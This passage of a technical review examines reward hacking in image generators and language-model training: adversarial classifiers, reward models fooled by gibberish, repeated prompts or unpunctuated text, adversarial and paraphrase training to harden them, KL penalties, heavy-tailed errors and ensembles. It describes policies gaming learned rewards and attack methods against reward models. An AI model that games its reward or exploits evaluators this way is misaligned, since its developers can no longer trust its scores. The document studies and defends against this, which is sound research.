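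*GradCheck* (2024) reports a far larger gap between classifiers during guidance. With a robust classifier, the share of images that the guiding classifier assigned to the requested class was over 80 percentage points higher than with a non-robust one, and FID was 100 points lower. The non-robust classifier therefore assigned fewer than 20% of the images it had guided to the requested class. Because guidance failed to raise the target score, this result is little evidence about false high scores. *GradCheck* attributes the failure to gradients that change direction from one denoising step to the next, and tries to stabilize them by averaging over steps and by classifying a prediction of the finished image. If the non-robust classifier was not trained on noisy images, that would explain why it did so much worse than Dhariwal and Nichol's.

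A generator's prior offers less protection when the images with false high scores look like ordinary photographs. *NatADiff* (2025) uses classifier guidance to make natural-looking images that a classifier mislabels. It randomly alters the image before computing the classifier's gradient, which weakens the meaningless part of the gradient and leads the diffusion model to add visible features of the wrong class. A generator may produce such images far more often than noise patterns. If images with false high scores made up 0.001 of the output in the earlier example, the threshold would fall from 52 to about 21.

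These experiments support the claim that robust classifiers give somewhat better guidance, but none of them measures how often people reject images that the guiding classifier, whether robust or ordinary, scores highly.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses a robust classifier to steer a flow model, which turns noise into an image along a learned path. The researchers ran the flow model backwards from real photographs, then trained the classifier to distinguish points on these reversed paths from points on the paths of newly generated images. Following the classifier's gradient moves an unfinished image towards a path that ends at a real photograph.

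| Correction on CIFAR-10 | Network evaluations per image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4.34 |
| None | 60 | 3.47 |
| Robust classifier, 5 corrections | 50 | 3.47 |
| Denoising network, 1 correction | 41 | 3.45 |
| Denoising network, 11 corrections | 51 | 3.37 |

The classifier improved the images, but so did running the original model for 20 more evaluations. A network trained to remove noise did better still, without adversarial training. When the researchers trained the classifier without adversarial examples, extra corrections gave inconsistent improvements, so robustness did help the classifier here. The researchers used only the denoising network in their larger experiment on ImageNet.

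### Guidance without a separate classifier

Ho and Salimans removed the separate classifier. Their method, classifier-free guidance, trains the diffusion model both with and without class labels. At each sampling step, the model predicts once with the label and once without, which doubles the number of passes through the network. The method then moves further in the direction from the unlabeled prediction to the labeled one. By Bayes' rule, this direction is the gradient of an implicit classifier, which *AdvDiff* (2023) describes as proportional to p(x | y) / p(x).

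Both probabilities come from a model trained to describe whole images, so this classifier should be less likely than an ordinary one to depend on a faint pattern merely because it separates the classes. It is still learned, though, and a high guidance scale multiplies any error in the difference between the two predictions.

Switching to classifier-free guidance has practical drawbacks. Kawar and colleagues point out that an external classifier makes it possible to add new classes without retraining the generator, and to steer an image towards several classes at once. Without that classifier, the generator itself has to learn every label or combination of labels.

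Classifier-free guidance also cannot optimize a property that the generator's labels do not describe. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, note that this guidance does not directly follow human preferences. To get images that people like, developers often fine-tune the generator on a learned reward instead, which brings back the risk of optimizing against a separate evaluator.

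### Fine-tuning on a learned reward

Two common rewards for text-to-image generators, HPS and PickScore, were made by fine-tuning CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, on people's choices between images. ImageReward is also trained on human preferences but builds on a different network. Some fine-tuning methods, such as DRaFT and AlignProp, send the reward's gradient back through the finished image to the generator's weights. Others, such as Flow-GRPO, use reinforcement learning and need only the reward's scores.

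The objective that Kim and Sim give for the gradient-based methods has no KL penalty. This corresponds to an infinite s in the guidance formula, so the prior has no influence on the best solution. Only the generator's starting weights and the limited length of training keep the images close to what it produced before training. Flow-GRPO does use a KL penalty.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token rather than by diffusion, for about 3,000 steps against several rewards. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and most quality measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Rewards that check whether the requested objects are present led to plain scenes with the objects in the centre. Under every reward, the generator also produced structural faults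 such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

The saturated colours look like a shortcut, but the structural faults may have a different cause. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty and one sound image. HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, which is close to chance. Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. If an extra arm doesn't change the reward, training neither encourages nor discourages it. Training could therefore make the generator worse at anatomy as a side effect of raising the score in other ways. MANIQA, a measure of image quality, however, scored the faulty image higher in 122 pairs.

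Hong and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate images from the trained generators. In the table, ORM is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
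| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

HPS training made the larger model's images more attractive but less realistic. The smaller model's images became more realistic whichever reward was used, despite visible faults. They were much worse to begin with, so the rewards may have still been able to improve them. Combining HPS with the object detector avoided the larger model's loss of realism, but Hong and colleagues still found saturated colours and structural faults in the images.

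The paper also introduces ArtifactReward, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. It scored the sound image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS gave the highest realism in both columns but lowered the aesthetic rating. GPT-4o and the model behind ArtifactReward are both language models given similar questions about realism, so they could share some errors, and human ratings would be stronger evidence.

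*PAST* (August 2026) describes the problem as unresolved and lists structural distortions, lost detail and uniform patterns as its typical signs.

### Small differences and steep rewards

The training algorithm can make the problem worse by magnifying small differences in score. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that CLIP and HPS give nearly equal scores to different images for the same prompt. GRPO then magnifies these gaps when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.281 and 0.282, the best one gets an advantage of 1.41. It would get the same advantage if the differences were a hundred times larger, so the generator learns as much from a trivial difference as from an important one.

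Random differences should mostly cancel over thousands of prompts, but this kind of scaling would turn a slight, consistent preference, such as one for brighter colours, into a strong push. The paper's evidence for low variation within prompts is example images and their scores, so it is unclear how much of the damage in actual training runs comes from this effect.

Kim and Sim look for the cause in the reward model's gradient. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack and measure how steeply the reward falls near an image:

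sharpness = average of [ r(x) − min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ].

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on HPS, the sharpness of the reward had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so images tended to score worse on these references when the reward was steeper. Sharpness and the reference scores can both drift as training proceeds, which could produce a strong correlation even if neither affected the other.

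The remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. At each step, the algorithm moves the generated image slightly in the direction that lowers its reward, then uses the gradient there to update the generator. It also makes a similar temporary change to the generator's weights. The aim is to favour images whose close neighbours also score well.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPS test prompts | HPS (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
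|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Flattening raised all three scores for both methods. This does not show that flattening prevents overoptimization, because the target score rose too, and flattening may only have improved optimization in the same number of steps. Without flattening, ReFL, another gradient-based method, scored higher on both references than AlignProp did with it, even though ReFL also raised the target score more. PickScore and ImageReward are themselves learned from human preferences and could share weaknesses with HPS. Kim and Sim also ran a survey with 17 raters, which they describe as too small for firm conclusions.

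Flattening would not help in the earlier linear example. The gradient of a linear score is the same at every point, so computing it at a slightly worse image changes nothing, and an optimizer would exploit the non-robust sum term exactly as before. Flattening can help only where the gradient changes over short distances. It is also unlikely to remove a preference for saturated colours, which remains after any tiny change to the image. If flattening reduces false high scores, that would suggest they came more from fine irregularities in the reward than from non-robust features in general.

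A fairer test would compare images at the same target score. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward while people judge the images to be worse, so a higher score on another learned reward cannot show whether it has happened. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It compares Flow-GRPO with a method that trains the reward alongside the generator, and its results show that generators with nearly the same target score can differ in quality. The two methods reached PickScores of 22.82 and 22.78, but the new method won 70% of comparisons on image quality. When the reward was the accuracy of written text in the image, both reached 0.91, and the new method won 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics.

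## Training a reward model to withstand optimization

Adversarial training for images relies on a search over pixel changes, which does not carry over directly to text because text has no agreed perturbation set and can't be changed in small steps. A reward model also has to rank pairs correctly, so each altered response must be paired with one that is clearly better or worse. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that the only reliable measure of a reward model's robustness had been how long a policy could train against it before reward hacking began.

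In place of the pixel search, researchers have generated altered responses with a paraphrasing model, a policy trained to attack, decoding guided by the reward model's scores, or small automatic edits.

### Equal scores for paraphrases

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, for instance, every correct solution has its final answer in a box and every wrong one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

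To train a steadier model, they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write a paraphrase ỹ of each training response y, and then minimized

E[ ( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )² ],

where s is the response's score in the training data and α is 10. The first term is ordinary regression. The second makes it costly to score a response and its paraphrase differently.

A single feature shows what the second term does. Suppose that the feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on both originals and paraphrases, and that its best weight under ordinary regression is u. If its values before and after paraphrasing have a correlation of ρ, the new best weight is

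u / ( 1 + 2α(1 − ρ) ).

With α = 10, a feature with ρ = 0.9 keeps a third of its weight, and one with ρ = 0.99 keeps 83%. The penalty would leave most of a preference for long answers in place, because paraphrases tend to be about as long as the originals. It also depends on how the average paraphrase changes a feature, whereas an optimizer searches for the wording that changes it most.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

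| RewardBench subset | Standard training, original pairs | Standard training, altered pairs | Paraphrase training, original pairs | Paraphrase training, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the drop in accuracy on difficult chat shrank by about half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of that reduction comes from a lower score on the original pairs. Accuracy on the altered pairs is the better measure, and it rose by three to four points on three subsets and fell by two on safety. The gains extended to changes very unlike paraphrases, but all 28 alterations were fixed in advance rather than found by searching against the model under test.

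### Responses found by an adversarial policy

Bukharin and colleagues do search. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that looks for responses on which two reward models disagree. With R₁ as the model under attack and R₂ as the second model, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the policy's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

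The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt, and the constant C keeps the second case below the first. The policy therefore has to reach an above-average score on R₁ before it gains anything by lowering R₂. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so most of the reward came from text that R₂ scored very low. Without this extra weight, the attack's success rate fell from 92.9% to 16.4%.

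Four human annotators judged 50 response pairs for each of three large reward models. They counted the attack as successful in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. Training a policy on the ordinary reward for three times the best number of steps succeeded in only 18% to 24% of cases.

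To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues keep the attacks that score above the threshold and cause unusually strong disagreement. They pair each one with an above-average ordinary response, label the ordinary response as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. They then train a new reward model from scratch with the usual pairwise loss and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks are so similar.

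Like Nakkiran's attack on image classifiers, which fooled one network while keeping ten others correct, this search selects for weaknesses that other models don't share. The attacks on the 340B Nemotron model did not fool the 70B one, as expected, because the 70B model had served as R₂ in that search. Attacks on the 70B model did not transfer to the 340B model either, which is more informative because a different model had served as R₂. By the earlier transfer test, many of these failures look like adversarial bugs. If both reward models rely on the same non-robust feature, Adv-RM's search gains little reward from exploiting it, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that every model overrates.

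### Errors found by guided decoding

A second reward model is unnecessary if the search can produce responses whose quality is known in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, get bad responses from a policy trained on preference data with the labels reversed. Their method, REFORM, writes a response one token at a time. At each position it considers the k tokens that this misaligned policy π⁻ finds most likely, and picks the one that maximizes

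r(x, y so far plus the token) + α log π⁻(token).

The first term raises the score, and the second keeps the text fluent. The candidate tokens all come from a policy that favours bad responses, so the result should still be bad.

A reverse search starts from a normally aligned policy and looks for good responses that the reward model scores too low. The paper's formula for this search minimizes the reward plus the same log probability, which would favour unlikely tokens, so the log probability presumably needs a minus sign.

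Pathmanathan and Huang apply both searches to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. They keep an altered bad response only if it outscores the original good one, and an altered good response only if it scores below the original bad one. They add these responses to the training data with the correct labels. The searches covered about 2,100 of the 42,537 pairs in Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless comparisons and about 3,800 of the 75,077 pairs in PKU BeaverTails.

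Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models on responses with added padding, repeated phrases, misspelled harmful words or capital letters. According to their abstract, retraining improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average, though capitalization was an exception in some of the results. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each set, either drop could be due to chance.

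Falsely high scores matter most under optimization, but REFORM had less of an advantage in finding them. Pathmanathan and Huang report that random edits and prompting a language model also found bad responses with high scores, at a rate similar to REFORM's. REFORM did clearly better at finding good responses with low scores.

### Four kinds of small change at once

Tamber and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same reward model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, with the search attacks described earlier. For random character and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps and inserted sentences, they make one change to each training response and add the penalty

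w · max( 0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y) )²,

where ỹ is the changed response and w sets the strength. This penalizes only a rise in score, since a typing error or an unrelated sentence may well make a response worse. For embedding perturbations, they start at a random point near the true embeddings, take one gradient step that raises the pairwise loss, and train on the clean and perturbed versions together. They also tried a paraphrase penalty like that of Wu and colleagues.

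Combined training uses every type of change except paraphrases. It perturbs every token's embedding and applies one of the other three changes, chosen at random, to each response. A run on the 3B model took about nine hours on four H100 processors.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of edits. Failures again count as 512 edits. Accuracy is the average over two benchmarks of unaltered pairs.

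| Training | Random edits | Token swaps | Suggested words | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3 |
| Random edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0 |
| Token swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2 |
| Embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3 |
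| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7 |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9 |

Combined training cut the success of token swaps by about a third and nearly eliminated the effect of inserted sentences. It hardly reduced the success of word replacements suggested by a masked language model, which the training did not include and which still succeeded 97.0% of the time. That figure may overstate the remaining weakness. Tamber and colleagues caution that many of these replacements fit the context, and they give an example in which the edits moved a harmful guide towards a refusal, which shows that such edits can improve a response.

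Robustness to one kind of change carried over only partly to the others. Training on token swaps helped considerably against random edits, but training on either swaps or edits did little against inserted sentences. For rerankers, which order search results, training on random edits slightly raised the failure rate on inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted sentences helped reward models somewhat against edits and swaps, but it didn't help rerankers. A developer therefore can't infer from a good result on swaps that a model will resist insertions.

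The weak result for paraphrase training seems to conflict with *reWordBench*. The two studies used different data and losses, but their different tests may be enough to explain the conflict. *reWordBench* used fixed rewordings, which resemble the random noise in the linear example, where most of the effects cancel. Tamber and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edits at each of up to 512 steps, so small effects could add up.

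### Policies trained on robust reward models

A reward model's resistance to search is useful to a developer only if it leads to better policies. All four groups tested whether it does, though they used different amounts of optimization and different judges.

| Method | Optimization | Judge or reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase training | Best of 64, and fine-tuning on the selected responses | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Up to 59% wins over standard training |
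| Adv-RM | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and a reward model | Improvement lasted two to three times as many steps |
| REFORM | Best of 16, PPO and direct preference optimization | Gemini | Similar or slightly less harmful responses |
| Combined training | Reinforcement learning, one pass through the prompts | Gemini 3 Flash | 46.3% wins, 42.6% losses |

Best-of-64 sampling amounts to at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence, so the paraphrase result applies to fairly mild optimization. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was both the judge and the writer of the training paraphrases, so the judge was not fully independent of the method. Pathmanathan and Huang stopped their PPO runs early and compared the finished policies. Their results indicate that the added data did little harm, but they do not show that a policy could train for longer.

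Tamber and colleagues trained 3B and 8B Llama policies with a KL penalty, using ordinary and robust reward models of the same size. The policies trained on robust reward models drifted less from the starting model per token. Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8B policies' responses to 1,774 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. At a KL weight of 0.01, the policy trained on the medium-strength robust model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. At 0.02, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. The average judge scores favoured it significantly at both weights, but it won only 52% and 54% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

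The preference is hard to attribute to reduced overoptimization. Against the starting model, the policy from the ordinary reward model won by 16.3 percentage points at a KL weight of 0.01 and by 12.2 at 0.02. The weaker penalty gave the better policy, so there is no sign that the ordinary run had passed its peak. The robust reward model may have been better from the start. To find out whether it also delays a decline, the experimenters would need to train both policies for much longer and plot a reference score during training.

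Bukharin and colleagues did plot such curves. In a synthetic setup with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model, Adv-RM raised the best gold score only slightly but largely prevented the later fall. With real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventionally trained reward model. This is the most direct evidence among the four studies that robust training can postpone overoptimization. A simpler method, which adds random responses to other prompts as bad examples, also performed well, so part of the benefit does not require adversarial search.

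Nearly all of these downstream results depend on learned judges. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as successful, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. The two language models were held to a stricter rule than people, because they had to prefer the same response in both orders, but the gap between them shows how much the choice of judge matters. Gemini 3 Flash comes from a different model family than the Llama reward models, so shared errors are less likely but still possible. A few hundred human comparisons between heavily optimized policies would be more convincing.

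### Removing weaknesses or making them harder to find

Robust training could stop a reward model from relying on non-robust features, or it could leave the model relying on them but make each one harder for a search to exploit. Either result would raise the average number of edits in Tamber and colleagues' experiments, but in the second case a policy trained for enough steps could still exploit the features.

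The average for token swaps rose from 94 to 272 edits partly because successful attacks took longer and partly because more attacks failed, and each failure counts as 512 edits. Successful attacks needed about 73 edits on average before combined training and 141 after it, when about a third of attacks failed within the limit. A larger limit would probably turn some of those failures into successes, as it did for the robust retriever. These results suggest that training mostly increased the number of edits an attack needs.

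One reason to expect this is that training uses one edit at a time. In the linear example, suppose each training edit shifts one randomly chosen coordinate by 0.04. The average squared change in score is then proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The robust first coordinate contributes 1 to that sum, and the 10,000 weak coordinates together also contribute 1 (10,000 × 0.01²). The penalty is therefore the same for both, although an optimizer that can shift every coordinate gains 100 times as much from the weak ones. A feature spread thinly over many words could survive such training in the same way. Embedding perturbations change all tokens together, so they should be better at exposing these features, but on their own they gave only weak protection.

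The accuracy figures suggest the same thing. A model that stops using patterns that really predict preferences should do worse on unaltered pairs. Combined training lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and the model's loss on held-out comparisons fell slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177. That would make sense if the training had mainly removed adversarial bugs, which contribute nothing to accuracy. However, Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength of each method because it gave the lowest held-out loss, so they had already excluded settings that raised the loss substantially. The high-strength version of their 8B model had a higher loss than the ordinary one. Policies trained on it were still about as good as those from the medium-strength model, so its robustness may have outweighed its lost accuracy.

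Adv-RM is the best evidence that training can actually remove a reward model's weaknesses, since the same attack stopped working after two rounds. But the training data came from that attack, so a different search might still succeed. Some of the longer runs also eventually declined, which would need another explanation if no weaknesses remained.

*HARVE* (2026) removes reliance more literally. A scalar reward model computes its score as a weighted sum, r = wᵀh, of the numbers h in its last internal layer. The method uses a small set of matched good and hacked responses to find directions in h that go with particular kinds of hacking, then deletes the part of w that lies along them:

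w′ = w − U Uᵀ w,

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions. The edited score no longer changes when h moves along any of them. *HARVE* reports better robustness than fine-tuning across eight reward models, with general ability intact, on a benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 hacking patterns. The guarantee covers only the directions in U. An optimizer could find a pattern outside the 13, or a version of a known one that moves h in a new direction.

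The relabeling test described earlier would separate the two explanations more clearly. An experimenter could run it on token swaps that succeed against an ordinary reward model and on swaps that succeed against a robust one. If a model learned anything useful about normal comparisons from the first set but not the second, robust training would have removed reliance on predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues got a similar result with image classifiers.

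### The comparison with images

Robust training has helped image classifiers much more, but with a larger loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. The reward model of Tamber and colleagues lost almost no accuracy but still failed in most searches. The attacks are not equivalent, because changing each pixel by 8 brightness levels leaves the object in a photograph recognizable, while 512 edits can replace an entire answer. Some of the resulting texts may deserve their higher scores.

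The more important difference is that gradient ascent against a robust image classifier can turn a blurred patch of colour into a recognizable animal without an image generator, but none of the four studies tested for an equivalent result in text. That would mean starting from random words or an irrelevant answer and reaching a good answer by optimizing only the reward model's score. The studies instead measured ranking accuracy, resistance to edits, and the quality of policies that could already write well.

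Those policies correspond more closely to robust classifier guidance, in which a diffusion model keeps the images realistic. A pretrained language model does the same for text, so a fluent, helpful answer after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the reward model alone could have led to it. The benefit is also modest in both cases.

The readable word replacements don't provide such a demonstration, because a masked language model proposed the words. An experiment could reuse the setup of Zhang and colleagues, in which the attack model had no KL penalty and wrote only gibberish. It would train one attack model against an ordinary reward model and another against a robust one, with both reward models trained on the same data. Reinforcement learning might fail to reach readable text from that starting point, so the experimenter should also optimize irrelevant answers by swapping tokens,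 without a second model to suggest words. People would then rate the results at equal target scores. If robust training works for text as it does for images, the texts optimized against the robust model should begin to answer the question.

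## Limiting the optimization or retraining the evaluator as it proceeds

Even after combined training, the reward model of Tamber and colleagues failed in most searches, so a developer still has to decide how hard to optimize against it. The developer can also keep an ordinary reward model and limit the harm, mainly by stopping early, penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point, combining several reward models, or collecting new human labels as the policy changes. With these methods, the reward model only has to correctly score the text that the policy actually writes, not every possible text.

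### Early stopping and KL penalties

For early stopping, the developer saves copies of the policy during training, measures each copy's reference score and keeps the best one. This suits tasks where the reference score is easy to compute, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Human ratings may cost too much to collect every few hundred steps. Early stopping also cannot produce a better policy than the best one in that run.

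With a KL penalty, the developer needs a reference score to choose the penalty's weight β, but not during the run. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the reference. At β = 0.001, the reference score collapsed. At β = 0.01, it peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell, so the stronger penalty did not prevent overoptimization either.

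The penalty is the same for a real improvement and an exploit if they were equally improbable under the original policy, because it does not depend on whether the reward model scores an answer correctly. The reward an exploit can gain for a given penalty depends on how large the reward model's errors can get.

### Large rewards at a small KL divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the target score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential:

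e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every a > 0.

Suppose that a few answers get huge scores by mistake. A new policy can raise the combined probability of all answers with an error above some threshold T to c/T, and otherwise keep the original proportions. Each of these answers gains more than T points from its error, so together they add at least about c points to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

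(c/T) · log( (c/T) / P(X > T) ).

As T rises, the policy has to produce these answers less often. They were also less likely to begin with, which makes the logarithm larger, but with heavy tails the logarithm grows too slowly to offset the drop in frequency. The table shows the calculation for c = 10 with a heavy-tailed error and an exponential one, which counts as light-tailed.

| Chance of an error above T | T | New share of such answers | Gain in average score | KL (nats) |
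|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/T³ (heavy) | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/T³ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−T) (light) | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^(−T) (light) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

In the second row, even a penalty weight of 100 would subtract only 0.03 points from a gain of 15. The policy writes the same kind of answer as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its true quality hardly changes. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors make the target score heavy-tailed while true quality is light-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence close to zero, with quality no better than the original policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

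The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Reinforcement learning trains only on answers the policy samples, and in the second row the original policy would produce a suitable one about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Kwa and colleagues think the target score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training.

They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit. Each kind of tail has a similar effect when a developer instead keeps only the answers that score above a high threshold, which is close to best-of-n sampling. The problem with heavy tails is therefore not peculiar to KL penalties.

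Capping the score of each answer prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but capping only the average does not. Once the average reaches the cap, the policy gains most by reducing its KL divergence, and rare answers with enormous scores keep the average high with the least divergence. A cap can do harm when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large profits or avoid very large losses.

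### The tails of real reward models

A reward model that reads texts of limited length has a maximum score, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, what matters is whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range a policy could reach.

Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were both close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the better test because a policy starts from ordinary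 text.

Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also ran a faster version of the GCG search against Starling, on sequences of 133 tokens. If a policy wrote the highest-reward sequence from this search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points. Best-of-n sampling would reach the same KL divergence by choosing the best of about 1.7 million answers.

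The newer reward model gave gibberish 43.78 points, so much higher false scores exist, but reaching them also seems to take many nats. By the earlier rough estimate, always writing such a response gains only about one point over GPT-5's average for every 900 nats. Neither search covers all possible texts, so an exploit that takes fewer nats per point could still exist.

Light tails alone do not prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues saw the reference score fall, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happened because errors were not independent of quality. The text with the largest errors may also be worse than average. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling answers when their errors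 are large and positive. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because the better middling answers need smaller errors to pass the threshold. Their point still holds, because average quality would keep rising if the error had the same distribution for every answer.

To fix this dependence, a developer has to change which errors the reward model makes or which of its scores the policy's training relies on, since changing β can't fix it.

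### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores: using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. Here is the score each method gives three kinds of answer when λ = 0.5.

| Answer and its three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
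|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer: 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploits one model: 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Exploits all three: 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean still ranks the answer that exploits one model above the good answer. The lowest score avoids this as long as at least one model does not overrate the exploiting answer, and the variance penalty avoids it because the models disagree about that answer. All three methods rank the answer that exploits every model above the good answer.

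The non-robust features account predicts that the last row will be common, because models trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Suppose an ensemble's members all learn the sum term of the linear example, but each member's 10,000 weights contain independent random errors as large as the weights themselves. Raising every coordinate by 0.04 still adds 4 points to each member's score, give or take about 0.04, because the errors mostly cancel. The members would therefore agree almost perfectly on this false high score, even though their individual weights differ greatly.

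Ono and colleagues report that earlier experiments with ensembles reduced reward hacking in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. They also cite later work by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because policies still exploit spurious features that all the members agree on. This fits the prediction, but visible shortcuts would produce the same result.

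Greater differences between ensemble members should help. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding that ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs with different random seeds. But separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even separately fine-tuned members require extra memory and compute. *Scalable Ensembling* avoids most of this overhead by giving one shared language model several output layers and taking the lowest score. The members share their internal features as well as their data, which probably makes them less likely to disagree about a bad feature.

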